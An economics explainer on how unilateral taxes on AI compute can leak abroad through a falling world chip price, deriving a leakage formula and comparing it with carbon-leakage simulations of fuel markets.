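# The chip-price channel of leakage from unilateral AI compute taxes

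## Compute taxes, AI chips and the two ways activity can leak abroad

A compute tax is a tax on AI chips, on their use, or on the computation used to train or run AI models. An AI chip, also called an accelerator or a GPU, is a processor built for this work. Developers use these chips to train a model, which means producing it from data, and then to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Training and inference both require many chips, so a tax that makes chips or chip time more expensive should reduce both.

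If one country or group of countries taxes compute and the rest of the world does not, some of the activity lost at home may be replaced by activity abroad. Economists call this leakage. The familiar form is a company moving its data centre across the border. Leakage can also happen without anyone relocating. When developers in the taxed region buy fewer chips, the world price of chips falls and developers elsewhere buy more. The size of this second effect depends on how chip makers and foreign buyers respond to price.

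### Where the tax can fall

A government can tax AI compute at several points between the chip factory and the user. It can tax chips when a company buys or imports them, or tax data centres through the operator's revenue or electricity bill. It can tax the hours of chip time that cloud companies rent out. It can also tax the arithmetic that chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which would let it single out large training runs. Or it can tax tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and for which providers commonly bill.

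The choice of what to tax determines which activity escapes the tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a token tax mostly misses the training of new models, because it applies to the sale of a finished one. A tax on purchases of data-centre time covers both training and inference, but a large company can avoid it by building its own data centre, unless the government also taxes internal use. An electricity tax has the widest coverage, since every chip needs power. But an operator can cut its bill by replacing old chips with newer ones that do more work per kilowatt-hour, so a pure electricity tax could temporarily increase orders for new chips.

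*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for token taxes, compares taxing tokens with taxing FLOPs. If a provider improves its model so that 1,000 tokens of output take half as many FLOPs, the FLOP tax on that output halves and the token tax stays the same. Irwin, Wu and Barez count this in favour of the token tax, because they want a tax that tracks the human work AI displaces. Someone who wants to limit computation might well count it against the token tax.

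### Revenue and risk

Most of the American proposals aim to raise money. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*), so if AI shifts income from wages to capital, which is taxed less, the government will collect less. Data centres also push up electricity prices and strain water supplies, and some sponsors want the operators to pay for that.

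Other supporters want to slow AI down, or at least make developers pay for the danger they create. Faivre and Cen treat catastrophic risk, such as losing control of an AI system or someone using one to develop a bioweapon, as a harm that falls on everyone while the developer keeps the profit. For this risk, they lean towards a tax on exceptional profits. They think firms would restructure to avoid any threshold set in training computation.

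How much leakage matters depends on the motive for the tax. A finance ministry loses revenue when a data centre moves away, but it loses nothing directly when a developer on another continent buys cheaper chips. That purchase does matter to someone worried about dangerous AI, because a model trained in the untaxed region may do as much harm as one trained at home.

### What politicians proposed in 2026

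In a list that the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in October, Ramzanali sets out 34 taxes for local, state and federal governments, without recommending any in particular. Ten concern data centres, including levies on gross receipts, electricity and cloud computing. Two concern chips: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The token tax appears among the taxes on AI companies and their products. Much of the rest, such as a layoff tax, a wealth tax and a tax on data brokers, has little to do with compute, and perhaps a third of the taxes on the list would fall on it directly.

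Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a more detailed plan on 6 August. The plan, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, 2026), would charge data-centre operators a low single-digit percentage of the gross receipts of their US sites. It would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment. Losing that deduction would act much like a small tax on buying chips.

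Much of the plan deals with companies that run their own AI in their own buildings. These companies don't sell their computation, so they have no receipts to tax. The staff would therefore calculate a minimum figure by adding a profit margin to the cost of assets, rent, wages and electricity, and tax that figure whenever it exceeds actual receipts. They suggest applying this rule to, for example, operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets and sites that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services.

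The staff do not expect the tax to slow data-centre construction. They estimate that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres this year, and they see no sign of that spending slowing. If they are right, chip demand would barely fall and almost no activity would leak abroad. They leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers.

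On the same day, Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House, proposing a token tax whose rate would rise with unemployment. According to the website PolicyRisk, when a broad measure of unemployment is 5 percent or less, a company would owe 2 percent of the value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its AI sales, whichever is more. One of the bill's backers said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the bill uses both measures to guard against companies redefining the token to escape the tax. A few days later, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed a federal charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year.

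President Trump, by contrast, threatened at a news conference on 20 November to impose "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. According to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026), Trump gave no design or start date and had not yet told his own officials. He did say he would not allow a project in Finland. Google had committed 13 billion euros to computing infrastructure there in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*).

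Combined with a compute tax at home, a penalty of this kind would discourage American firms from moving abroad. It would not prevent chips from becoming cheaper for foreign developers as American firms buy fewer. If American firms dropped their foreign projects without building the same capacity at home, even more chips would be available to those developers.

### The nearest thing in force

Virginia already collects something close to a compute tax. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), data-centre operators have owed 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use since 1 July 2026, and the tax expires on 1 July 2028. It applies to data centres whether or not they run AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* describes it as the first of its kind.

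At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full load all year would owe about $9.6 million, far less than its chips cost. The state also keeps no more than $600 million a year and refunds the excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. Revenue reaches that cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. Beyond that point, the effective rate per kilowatt-hour falls as the industry expands. A tax like this in one state could hardly move the world price of chips.

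Of the taxes aimed at data centres, Virginia's levy is the closest to a compute tax, but other taxes also fall on compute. Faivre and Cen observe that governments outside the United States already charge general consumption taxes on cloud services. A tariff on AI chips would in effect be a compute tax.

### Who makes the chips and who uses them

A tax that substantially reduces compute use will also reduce orders for the same few products, whatever it is levied on. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors and joins each one to its memory, a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Several of these steps are currently short of capacity.

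Some developers buy chips and install them in their own data centres. Others rent, by the hour or on contracts that run for years. The Senate staff describe hyperscalers that promise to lease all of a data centre's servers before it is built, and owners that lease computing power to a direct competitor. Renting lets developers use chips in another country. For instance, according to press reports that Deutscher cites, Chinese firms train models in data centres in Malaysia because US export rules bar them from buying the most advanced chips directly. A developer barred from buying chips gains nothing from a lower price unless it can rent from somebody who gets the discount.

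### Two channels

The leakage rate is the rise in compute use in the untaxed region divided by the fall in the taxed region. At a rate of zero, world compute use falls by the full amount of the taxed region's cut, while at 100 percent it does not fall at all.

Leakage can arise through two channels. In the relocation channel, developers or their customers move activity out of the taxed region. In the price channel, lower demand in the taxed region cuts the world price of chips or cloud time.

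A hypothetical example shows the difference between relocation and the price channel. Suppose that, before the tax, developers install 600,000 chips a year in the taxed region and 400,000 elsewhere. After the market adjusts to the tax, the taxed region installs 100,000 fewer. Its developers install 30,000 of those across the border instead, which is relocation. The other 70,000 have no buyer at the old price, so the chip maker lowers its price to sell some of them. Companies in the untaxed region, which may never have done business in the taxed one, then install 20,000 more than they otherwise would have. This is the price channel, and it doesn't require any firm to move. Installations rise by 50,000 abroad and fall by 100,000 at home, so the leakage rate is 50 percent and worldwide installations fall by 50,000 a year.

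The channels also interact. Relocated chips still count as demand, so only the 70,000 chips that nobody wanted push the price down. If a government blocked all relocation, the chip price would therefore fall further and cause more leakage through that channel, though total leakage would probably be lower.

### What critics and researchers mean by leakage

The best-known objection to a compute tax is that activity would move abroad. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this argument and three others. ITIF rejects the tax as a source of revenue because it calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57 percent, would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. It rejects the tax as insurance against job losses because it thinks mass unemployment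 very unlikely, with at most 8 percent of jobs at high risk of automation. It also argues that more expensive AI would slow productivity growth, which official projections already put at only 1.4 percent a year to 2035.

ITIF's remaining argument is that the tax would send investment abroad without slowing global AI development, which implies a leakage rate close to 100 percent. ITIF gives no estimate to support this. It notes that AI firms are already looking for sites abroad as American politicians resist data centres at home, with Brazil and Mexico as the newest destinations and the United Arab Emirates as a long-standing contender. This is decent evidence that companies can build elsewhere, but it falls far short of showing that nearly every chip a tax keeps out of the United States would run abroad instead.

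Others make similar claims with less certainty. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota warned in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that when a government taxes AI "it goes elsewhere", or develops more slowly at home than in other parts of the world. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, whom Leddy quotes, worry that Wyden's plan to end the equipment deduction would drive investment overseas because it would not apply to foreign data centres. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that technology companies had long protected their tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave, but that this threat weakened somewhat when other states began to consider their own restrictions.

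The research papers treat the subject more carefully, but they too focus on relocation. Faivre and Cen use the word "leakage" for firms that shift data centres, model training or reported profits to places with lower taxes. They propose that governments act together or tax consumption, which is harder to move. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax on consumption. A company would owe the tax where its customer is, so it would gain nothing by running the model from a data centre in a tax haven. They concede that leading firms might still move their headquarters if the tax were high.

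Coordination would help against both channels because it leaves fewer buyers outside the tax, but taxing at the point of use helps only against relocation. A token tax that reduces AI use in the taxed region also reduces the number of chips providers need, wherever those chips are located. This lowers the chip price for buyers elsewhere, just as a tax on the chips themselves would.

Neither paper follows the effect that far. Irwin and colleagues ask for economic models of pass-through, the share of a tax that shows up in the price a buyer pays, but they mean pass-through from AI companies to their customers, one step down the supply chain from the chip maker. Faivre and Cen come closer with a textbook account of a tax on buyers, in which the buyer pays more, including the tax, and the seller receives less. However, they apply it to a single market in which everybody pays the tax. Chip makers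 also sell to customers in countries without the tax, and those customers would get the lower price with no tax on top.

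## How a fall in taxed demand moves a competitive world price

When a country taxes fuel use, the world price of fuel drops and people elsewhere burn more of it. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, criticizes studies of measures such as fuel economy standards for typically leaving this effect out. The debate over compute taxes has the same gap. Kortum and Weisbach (2025), in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*, call this price effect "indirect leakage" and relocation "direct leakage".

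The algebra of indirect leakage is easiest to apply to chips if many makers sell the same chip at one world price and are price takers, meaning that none is big enough to influence that price. The AI chip market isn't much like this, but the simple case shows which quantities matter.

### The leakage formula

Let p be the price a seller receives and t the tax per chip. Buyers in the taxed region pay p + t and everyone else pays p. The market clears when makers want to sell exactly as many chips as the two groups want to buy:

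S(p) = DT(p + t) + DU(p)

S is supply, DT is demand in the taxed region and DU is demand in the untaxed region. When the tax takes effect, the price falls until supply equals total demand again. As it falls, makers produce less, untaxed buyers buy more and some taxed buyers return to the market.

The supply elasticity, eS, is the percentage rise in chips supplied when their price rises by one percent. The demand elasticities, eT and eU, are the percentage falls in taxed and untaxed purchases when the price buyers pay rises by one percent. The taxed and untaxed regions' shares of world purchases before the tax are sT and sU.

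Now suppose the tax equals t percent of the original price, and the seller's price falls by x percent. As a percentage of all chips sold before the tax, the three groups change their behaviour as follows:

- Makers cut output by eS·x.
- Untaxed buyers increase their purchases by eU·sU·x.
- Taxed buyers, who now pay t − x percent more, cut their purchases by eT·sT·(t − x).

The chips that taxed buyers give up must either go unmade or go to somebody else, so eT·sT·(t − x) = eS·x + eU·sU·x. Solving for x gives the fraction of the tax by which the seller's price falls:

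x / t = eT·sT / (eS + eT·sT + eU·sU)

The numerator of this fraction is the response of taxed buyers to price, weighted by their share of the market. The denominator is the combined response of all buyers and chipmakers. A taxed region that buys most of the world's chips, and cuts back sharply when they cost more, will push the price down a lot. The price falls less if chipmakers or foreign buyers respond strongly to it.

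Dividing the rise in untaxed purchases by the fall in taxed purchases gives the leakage rate, and x cancels:

leakage rate = eU·sU / (eS + eU·sU)

When the price falls, foreign buyers buy more chips and makers produce fewer. The leakage rate is the foreign buyers' share of that combined response. Nearly every chip the taxed region gives up ends up abroad if makers barely react to the price, but makers cut output instead if foreign buyers barely react.

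The result does not depend on the taxed region's own elasticity, which determines how many chips the tax frees up but not where they go. It does not depend on the tax rate either, but only because the derivation assumes a small tax.

Carbon economists use the same fraction. Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues (2022) derive it in *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax* for a region that can tax both the extraction and the consumption of fuel. There, the fraction is the share of the total tax that should fall on extraction. They write it with the slopes of the foreign supply and demand curves. Multiplying each slope by the price and dividing by world sales gives the elasticity form above. Their version counts only foreign supply because the taxing region controls its own extraction, whereas eS here covers every chip maker in the world.

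*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) defines leakage for a tax on fuel users as the same ratio, with fuel in place of chips. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) also finds that leakage through the fuel market decreases with the supply elasticity and increases with the demand elasticity. It finds the opposite for leakage through lost competitiveness, the carbon counterpart of relocation. The price channel therefore deserves relatively more attention when supply responds little to price.

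### A 20 percent tax on three quarters of the market

Suppose the world buys a million chips a year and the taxed region accounts for 75 percent of them. Both demand elasticities are 0.7, which is an illustrative value, not an estimate for chips. The tax is 20 percent of the original price. The table gives the outcome for four supply elasticities.

| Supply elasticity | Seller's price | Taxed buyer's price | Taxed purchases | Untaxed purchases | World purchases | Leakage rate |
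|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.0% | +5.0% | −26,250 | +26,250 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | −11.7% | +8.3% | −43,750 | +20,417 | −23,333 | 47% |
| 1 | −6.2% | +13.8% | −72,574 | +10,809 | −61,765 | 15% |
| 3 | −2.8% | +17.2% | −90,101 | +4,966 | −85,135 | 5.5% |

When supply is fixed, the tax changes who buys the chips but not how many are sold. Makers sell a million chips at any price, so the price falls until buyers take them all. Boeters and Bollen (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures*, make the same point about fuel, where a supply elasticity of zero necessarily means 100 percent leakage. Habermacher (2015), in *Carbon Leakage*, derives the same result as a limit. At the other extreme, where supply is perfectly elastic, the fuel price doesn't move and only leakage through trade in goods remains.

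Even at a leakage rate of 100 percent, only 26,250 chips in the example move from taxed buyers to untaxed buyers abroad, less than 3 percent of the world total. Taxed buyers hardly cut back because the chip makers absorb three quarters of the tax. Inelastic supply therefore both shrinks the cut in purchases at home and lets buyers abroad offset more of it. Lowering the supply elasticity from 3 to 0.2 halves the reduction at home and cuts the reduction in world purchases by almost three quarters.

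While supply is fixed, the tax would not reduce computation even if every country joined. The seller's price would fall by the full 20 percent, buyers would pay what they paid before, and the world would still install a million chips. The tax would only raise money from the chip makers. Coordination between governments can reduce leakage only to the extent that makers respond to a lower price by making fewer chips.

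### Small taxing regions

The leakage formula implies that the price channel matters even for a country too small to have much effect on the world price. As the taxed region shrinks, sU approaches one and the leakage rate rises towards eU / (eS + eU), its highest value for given elasticities.

If the taxing region buys 1 percent of the world's chips, with a supply elasticity of 1 and everything else as before, its 20 percent tax lowers the world price by only 0.08 percent. But the buyers of the other 990,000 chips all get the lower price, and together they buy about 570 more, while the taxed region buys about 1,390 fewer. The leakage rate is therefore 41 percent, compared with 15 percent when the region buying three quarters of the chips levies the tax.

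Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020), in *Carbon Leakage in a Small Open Economy*, make this argument about Denmark, whose climate policy has small effects on prices in a very large market. Fæhn and colleagues make it about Norway. They ignore the effect of lower fuel prices on Norway's own welfare because they consider it too small to matter, but include the effect on consumption abroad, which may be as large as the effect at home.

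The same goes for Virginia's electricity tax on data centres. The number of chips it pushes abroad through the chip price must be small, but leakage as a share of whatever reduction the tax achieves could well be higher than under a national tax.

### The same price fall under a tariff

Trade economists know this price fall from the theory of tariffs. A country's terms of trade are the prices it gets for its exports relative to the prices it pays for its imports. A large importer's terms of trade improve when its tax pushes down the price of a foreign good. For a good that a country doesn't make, a tariff and a tax on domestic buyers are the same thing.

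Habermacher notes that regions that consume a large share of fuel have a reason to tax it even if burning it did no damage, because the tax lowers the price of their imports. In the fixed-supply example, with a chip price of $30,000, a $6,000 tax lowers the seller's price by $4,500 and raises the taxed buyer's cost by $1,500. The government collects about $4.3 billion, of which chip makers bear roughly $3.3 billion. Buyers in the untaxed region save $4,500 per chip, or $1.1 billion on the chips they would have bought anyway. The leakage is the additional chips they buy because of the lower price.

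The fall in the world price causes both the gain from cheaper imports and the leakage, so inflexible supply, which makes the price fall further, increases both. More responsive foreign buyers raise leakage but reduce the gain, because their extra purchases limit the fall in price. For an importer that wants to exploit its buying power, the textbook optimal tariff is one divided by the elasticity of the supply it faces. In the notation used here, that elasticity is (eS + eU·sU) / sT, because the importer can get more chips either from makers who expand production or from foreign buyers who buy less. If eS is 1, the elasticity is 1.57 and the optimal tariff is about 64 percent, which might appeal to a government with no stake in chip companies.

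The United States owns part of the chip supply, in the sense that Nvidia's profits are largely American. Fæhn and colleagues point out that a net exporter of a fuel gains when the price rises. By the same logic, it loses when the price falls. If an American tax lowered chip prices, Nvidia's shareholders would bear part of the sellers' loss, and suppliers such as TSMC and SK Hynix would bear the rest. This split affects who is better off after the tax but not the leakage rate, because developers abroad respond to the price regardless of whose profits fell.

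Evidence on who pays tariffs gives a rough check on the first formula. *Tariff Incidence* examines American sugar duties from 1890 to 1930, using weekly and sometimes daily prices in New York. The United States then consumed more than 20 percent of the world's sugar, and foreign exporters bore about 60 percent of a tariff increase. In the simple model, if American and foreign buyers respond equally to price, the seller's price can fall by at most the American share of consumption times the tax, or a little over 20 percent of the tax, even with fixed supply. To reach 60 percent, American demand would have to be several times as elastic as foreign demand, or exporters who usually supplied New York must have had trouble selling elsewhere at short notice. The formula also implies that cutting a duty raises the import price by as much as an equal increase lowers it, but the import price didn't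 move when Congress cut the duty.

Recent American tariffs provide evidence on the other side. According to Ossa and Redding, American importers, retailers and consumers bore most of the cost, and foreign exporters relatively little. If chip prices behaved the same way, there would be almost no leakage through the price channel. But those tariffs covered many goods, and for most of them the United States makes up far less than three quarters of the world market, so the formula implies a small price fall anyway. Neither episode settles what would happen to AI chips.

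### Taxing training only

A government worried about dangerous new models may prefer to tax training but not inference. Companies in the taxed region can then run existing models on the chips that developers no longer want for training, so those chips need not go abroad.

Suppose training in the taxed region accounts for 30 percent of world purchases, untaxed uses at home for 45 percent, and everything abroad for 25 percent. Suppose also that supply is fixed and all demand elasticities are 0.7. A 20 percent tax now lowers the seller's price by 6 percent, because it falls on a smaller part of the market. Developers buy 29,400 fewer chips for training in the taxed region. Of these, 18,900 go to untaxed uses at home and 10,500, or about 36 percent, go abroad. Because the elasticities are equal, the chips divide in proportion to the two market shares, 45 to 25.

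Only part of that 36 percent is used for training. If foreign buyers split their chips between training and other uses in the same ratio as buyers at home did before the tax, 40 percent of the 10,500 chips, or 4,200, go into training. Training worldwide then falls by 25,200 chips, even though the world has as many chips as before. The broad tax with fixed supply moves 26,250 chips abroad. If both regions divide their chips between uses as before, training rises abroad by as much as it falls at home, so the worldwide total does not change.

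This is an argument for a narrow tax when chip makers are at full capacity, but it depends on training demand and inference demand being unrelated. A developer that trains fewer models may have fewer to run, or may compensate by giving its models more computation for each answer. The tax authority also has to be able to tell which chips are being used for training.

The measured size of the leakage also depends on what is counted as leakage. The same issue arises in research on biofuels, because extra ethanol lowers fuel prices both at home and abroad. *The Implications of Alternative Biofuel Policies on Carbon Leakage* (Drabik, de Gorter and Just, 2010) therefore separates domestic from international leakage. An earlier paper by de Gorter (2010) also counts both, and contrasts this with the definition used by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, which implicitly nets out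 the domestic part.

Netting matters a great deal for a training tax. Total compute use in the taxed region falls by 29,400 minus 18,900, or 10,500 chips, and rises abroad by the same amount. Leakage is therefore 100 percent when measured by total compute, but 4,200 divided by 29,400, or 14 percent, when measured by training alone. The training measure is the relevant one for someone who wants to limit the training of new models.

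If supply can respond, with an elasticity of 0.2, about 46 percent of the reduction in taxed training shifts to other uses at home, 25 percent shifts abroad, and the remaining 29 percent becomes a cut in chip output. The netted leakage rate for total compute is 47 percent, the same as under the broad tax, because the chips that stay at home cancel out of the calculation.

### Where the assumptions could fail

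The formula depends on every buyer facing the same price apart from the tax. But a cloud company with a long contract doesn't get a discount when the market weakens, and export rules keep some foreign developers from buying the best chips at any price. Beck and colleagues observe that emissions cannot leak to a country with a binding limit on its own emissions. A binding limit on chip imports would work the same way. If such a limit applied to buyers who account for 10 of the 25 percentage points abroad, leakage at a supply elasticity of 0.2 would fall from 47 to 34 percent. With fixed supply, leakage would stay at 100 percent, because the remaining foreign buyers would buy all the chips that taxed buyers gave up.

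Price-taking chipmakers sell every chip whose price covers its cost. But Nvidia sets its own prices, and could respond to weaker American demand by ordering fewer chips from TSMC instead of cutting prices. It may also have been charging less than buyers would pay, in which case an American tax would first shorten the queue for chips, and developers abroad could get more of them with no change in price.

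The effect also depends on which chips each region buys. If the taxed region mostly buys the newest model and other countries mostly buy older or simpler ones, the newest model's price falls most, and foreign buyers benefit fully only if they can switch to it. But different chips compete for the same memory and packaging lines, so a drop in orders for one can let factories make more of another. The share sU should therefore count the buyers who can use either the chips the taxed region gives up or the chips factories can make in their place.

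For a tax of 20 percent, the small-tax approximation is close to the exact result. With constant elasticities and fixed supply, the exact fall in the seller's price is 14.3 percent, compared with 15 percent under the approximation. At a supply elasticity of 1, exact leakage is 15.5 percent, compared with 14.9 percent. A tax as large as the original price raises exact leakage only to about 18 percent.

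A bigger danger is that the elasticities themselves change as the policy tightens. Boeters and Bollen show how this can happen in the standard model of fuel supply, which combines a fixed natural resource with inputs that producers can vary. The resource's share of the value of output can change, and the supply elasticity changes with it. In their simulations, this makes little difference for small coalitions with moderate targets, but for large coalitions with ambitious targets, the leakage from each further cut in emissions rises sharply. They regard that rise as an undesirable product of the model and prefer a version with a constant elasticity. Chip factories' existing buildings and machines are also a fixed factor, so supply may not respond to a deep cut in demand as it does to a shallow one.

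The last simplification is that everything happens in a single period. For fuel, Habermacher thinks this is the worst mistake in the leakage literature, because an oil company can sell next year what it doesn't sell this year. Most models ignore this and so find modest leakage. Once Habermacher allows for depletion, leakage from a regional tax approaches 100 percent in the long run, unless a new technology or a global policy ends the use of fuel soon enough.

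Time probably has the opposite effect for chips. Factories can't store unused capacity for later, and warehoused chips lose value as better ones come out. Over several years, though, makers can decide whether to build more factories, so their response to a lasting fall in price should grow. Leakage from a permanent tax would then start high and decline. The market for rented chip time may respond slowest of all at first. Owners of chips already in data centres will keep renting them out as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs, so a tax on use could lower rents considerably before it leads anyone to install fewer chips.

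## What simulations of carbon taxes found about fuel prices

Economists have estimated leakage from carbon taxes since the early 1990s, mostly with general equilibrium models, which simulate the world economy with all prices adjusting together. The modeller starts with data on what each region produced, burned and traded in a base year, and chooses elasticities that describe how producers and consumers react to prices. The modeller then adds a carbon tax in some regions and solves for the new prices at which every market clears. These studies calculate the leakage rate from emissions instead of chips.

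Simulations of carbon taxes can include several fuels at once, along with trade in steel, chemicals and other goods, so they capture relocation as well as the price channel. But their supply elasticities are assumptions, so the simulations show how strongly leakage depends on those elasticities without estimating them. *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage* (Carbone, 2013) reports that simulations usually predict leakage of 10 to 30 percent of the taxed region's emissions cut.

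### Early models and the importance of coal

Felder and Rutherford (1993), in *Unilateral CO2 Reductions and Carbon Leakage*, simulated six world regions from 1990 to 2100 in ten-year steps. Only the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cut its emissions. Other regions then produced more basic materials (relocation). The OECD also imported less oil, so the world oil price fell and the other regions used more energy for each unit of output. They concluded that the integration of the world's fuel markets was the most important explanation for leakage.

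Much of the later work simulated the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which industrialised countries agreed to limit their emissions. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a model by Paltsev with a leakage rate of 10.5 percent, and a range of 5 to 15 percent under other assumptions about trade and capital mobility. *Decomposing Carbon Leakage* (Bollen, Manders and Timmer, 2000) found a rate of about 20 percent, and the choice of policy made little difference. Leakage could be much higher in a 2005 model by Babiker, reaching 130 percent with imperfect competition between firms, according to the review *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?* (Elliott and Fullerton, 2013). The price channel alone cannot exceed 100 percent, so the excess must come from relocation or some other feature of the model.

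Burniaux and Oliveira Martins (2000), in *Carbon Emission Leakages*, examined which assumptions most affect leakage. Their model had two regions, two goods and three kinds of energy (coal, oil and a low-carbon source), and goods and capital could cross the border. Because the model was small, they could vary many parameters over wide ranges. They took their data from GREEN, a much larger OECD model, and had the industrialised countries cut emissions. The supply elasticity of coal was critical. Capital mobility and the ease with which buyers substitute foreign goods for domestic ones mattered less. When the coal elasticity was set at 10, raising the trade elasticity from 0 to 100 increased leakage only from 3 to 5 percent.

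Coal has this much influence because it emits the most carbon dioxide per unit of energy. A carbon tax lowers demand for both coal and oil. If coal mines cut output sharply when the price drops slightly, the coal price hardly moves while the oil price falls. Users abroad then have a reason to switch from coal to oil, which offsets some, and in some cases all, of the emissions that cheaper oil causes. If mines cut output only a little even when the price drops a lot, coal gets cheaper too, and users abroad burn more of it.

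Burniaux and Oliveira Martins found that leakage stayed small over most of the range they tried, and they rejected the idea that it makes action by a large group of countries pointless. But they warned that leakage from one further cut in emissions can be much higher than the average.

Modellers disagree widely about the supply elasticity of coal. Carbone uses 1. Winchester and Rausch, in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Emissions Leakage* (2013), give 0.8 to 1.2 as the typical range in large models, and 0.5 to 0.8 for natural gas. Boeters and Bollen, who found hardly any recent estimates, settled on 4 for coal and 1 for oil and gas. For a single fuel with a demand elasticity of 0.7 and a taxed region that burns a quarter of the world's supply, using a supply elasticity of 4 instead of 1 cuts leakage in the formula from 34 to 12 percent. Quirion (2011) re-examined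 fuel supply elasticities and concluded that most models do not seem to overestimate leakage through the coal price.

### Freezing the fuel price

Boeters and Bollen separated the two channels by running their simulations twice, once normally and once with fuel prices frozen at the level they would have reached without the policy. With frozen prices, only trade in goods can cause leakage. They used the WorldScan model, with nine regions and 13 sectors. They simulated three coalitions: Europe alone, the industrialised countries except Russia, and the same group plus China. Each coalition had to cut its 2020 emissions to 80 percent of their 2004 level, and then cut further to offset any leakage.

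They did all this with both the standard model of fuel supply and their own version with a constant elasticity.

| Coalition | Leakage, standard supply | With fuel prices frozen | Leakage, constant elasticity | With fuel prices frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33.1% | −1.0% | 30.5% | 2.3% |
| Industrialised countries except Russia | 24.3% | 0.4% | 17.9% | −0.6% |
| The same plus China | 27.8% | 5.7% | 10.0% | 1.9% |

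When Europe acts alone, the price channel accounts for nearly all of the leakage. Holding the fuel price fixed also lowers the carbon price Europe needs from $29 a tonne in the standard version to $15, partly because Europe no longer has to compensate for extra emissions elsewhere. In the coalition with China, holding fuel prices fixed removes about four fifths of the leakage.

An OECD paper, *Is there a case for carbon based border tax adjustment*, finds that leakage from small coalitions is typically small and comes mainly from lost competitiveness, not from cheaper fuel. The leakage formula, by contrast, gives small regions the highest leakage rates through the price channel. Different assumptions about fuel supply may explain the disagreement. Böhringer and Rosendahl, who simulated EU climate policy, found that the fuel channel dominates unless fuel supply is quite elastic and fuel demand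 quite inelastic.

### Why adding China raised leakage

With standard fuel supply, leakage goes up when China joins, although fewer countries are left for emissions to leak to. Boeters and Bollen traced this to the changing supply elasticity in the standard model. If s is the fixed natural resource's share of the value of output, and σ measures how easily producers can replace the resource with labour, machines and other inputs, then:

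supply elasticity = σ(1 − s) / s

Modellers can observe s but not σ, so they choose σ to give the supply elasticity they want, in this case about 4 for coal.

The problem comes from the baseline, in which the coal price rises 83 percent between 2004 and 2020. In the model, the extra revenue goes to the owners of the resource, whose share of the value of Chinese coal rises from 22 to 59 percent. To keep the supply elasticity near 4, Boeters and Bollen have to raise σ from about 1.2 to 5.7. But when σ is above 1, a fall in demand raises the resource's share further, which lowers the supply elasticity.

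A σ above 1 also means that producers can make some fuel from the resource alone, with no miners or machines. Output therefore cannot fall below s raised to the power σ/(σ − 1), which is about 53 percent of baseline production for Chinese coal. When the coalition tries to burn less coal than that, the mines keep producing and have to sell abroad. India's leakage rises to almost 14 times its initial level, nearly all of it from power stations that burn cheap coal from China and the United States.

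For any given percentage cut, average leakage falls as the coalition grows, even in the standard model, so coalition size isn't really to blame. China makes the difference because its emissions were growing fast. The common target therefore required a 34 percent cut from the baseline in the coalition with China, compared with about 20 percent in the other two. Compensating for leakage raised the required cut to 46 percent. China also exports coal in the simulation, and Boeters and Bollen conclude that the presence of fuel exporters matters more than the size of the group. With a constant supply elasticity, the coalition with China has the lowest leakage of the three.

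### What border adjustments removed

A border adjustment charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods and often refunds the carbon tax to exporters. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) reports the results of EMF 29, a comparison of such measures by the Energy Modeling Forum, which has modelling teams run the same scenarios. All the models used the same base data, and in each a coalition of developed countries cut its emissions until world emissions had fallen by 10 percent. Mean leakage was 12 percent without a border adjustment, with a range of 5 to 19 percent across the models, and 8 percent with one, with a range of 2 to 12 percent.

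The border adjustment did more for industry than for the climate. With it, the coalition's output of energy-intensive goods fell by 1 percent instead of 2.8 percent. It also shifted much of the cost to other countries. The coalition's national income losses were three times those of the rest of the world without the adjustment and equal to them with it.

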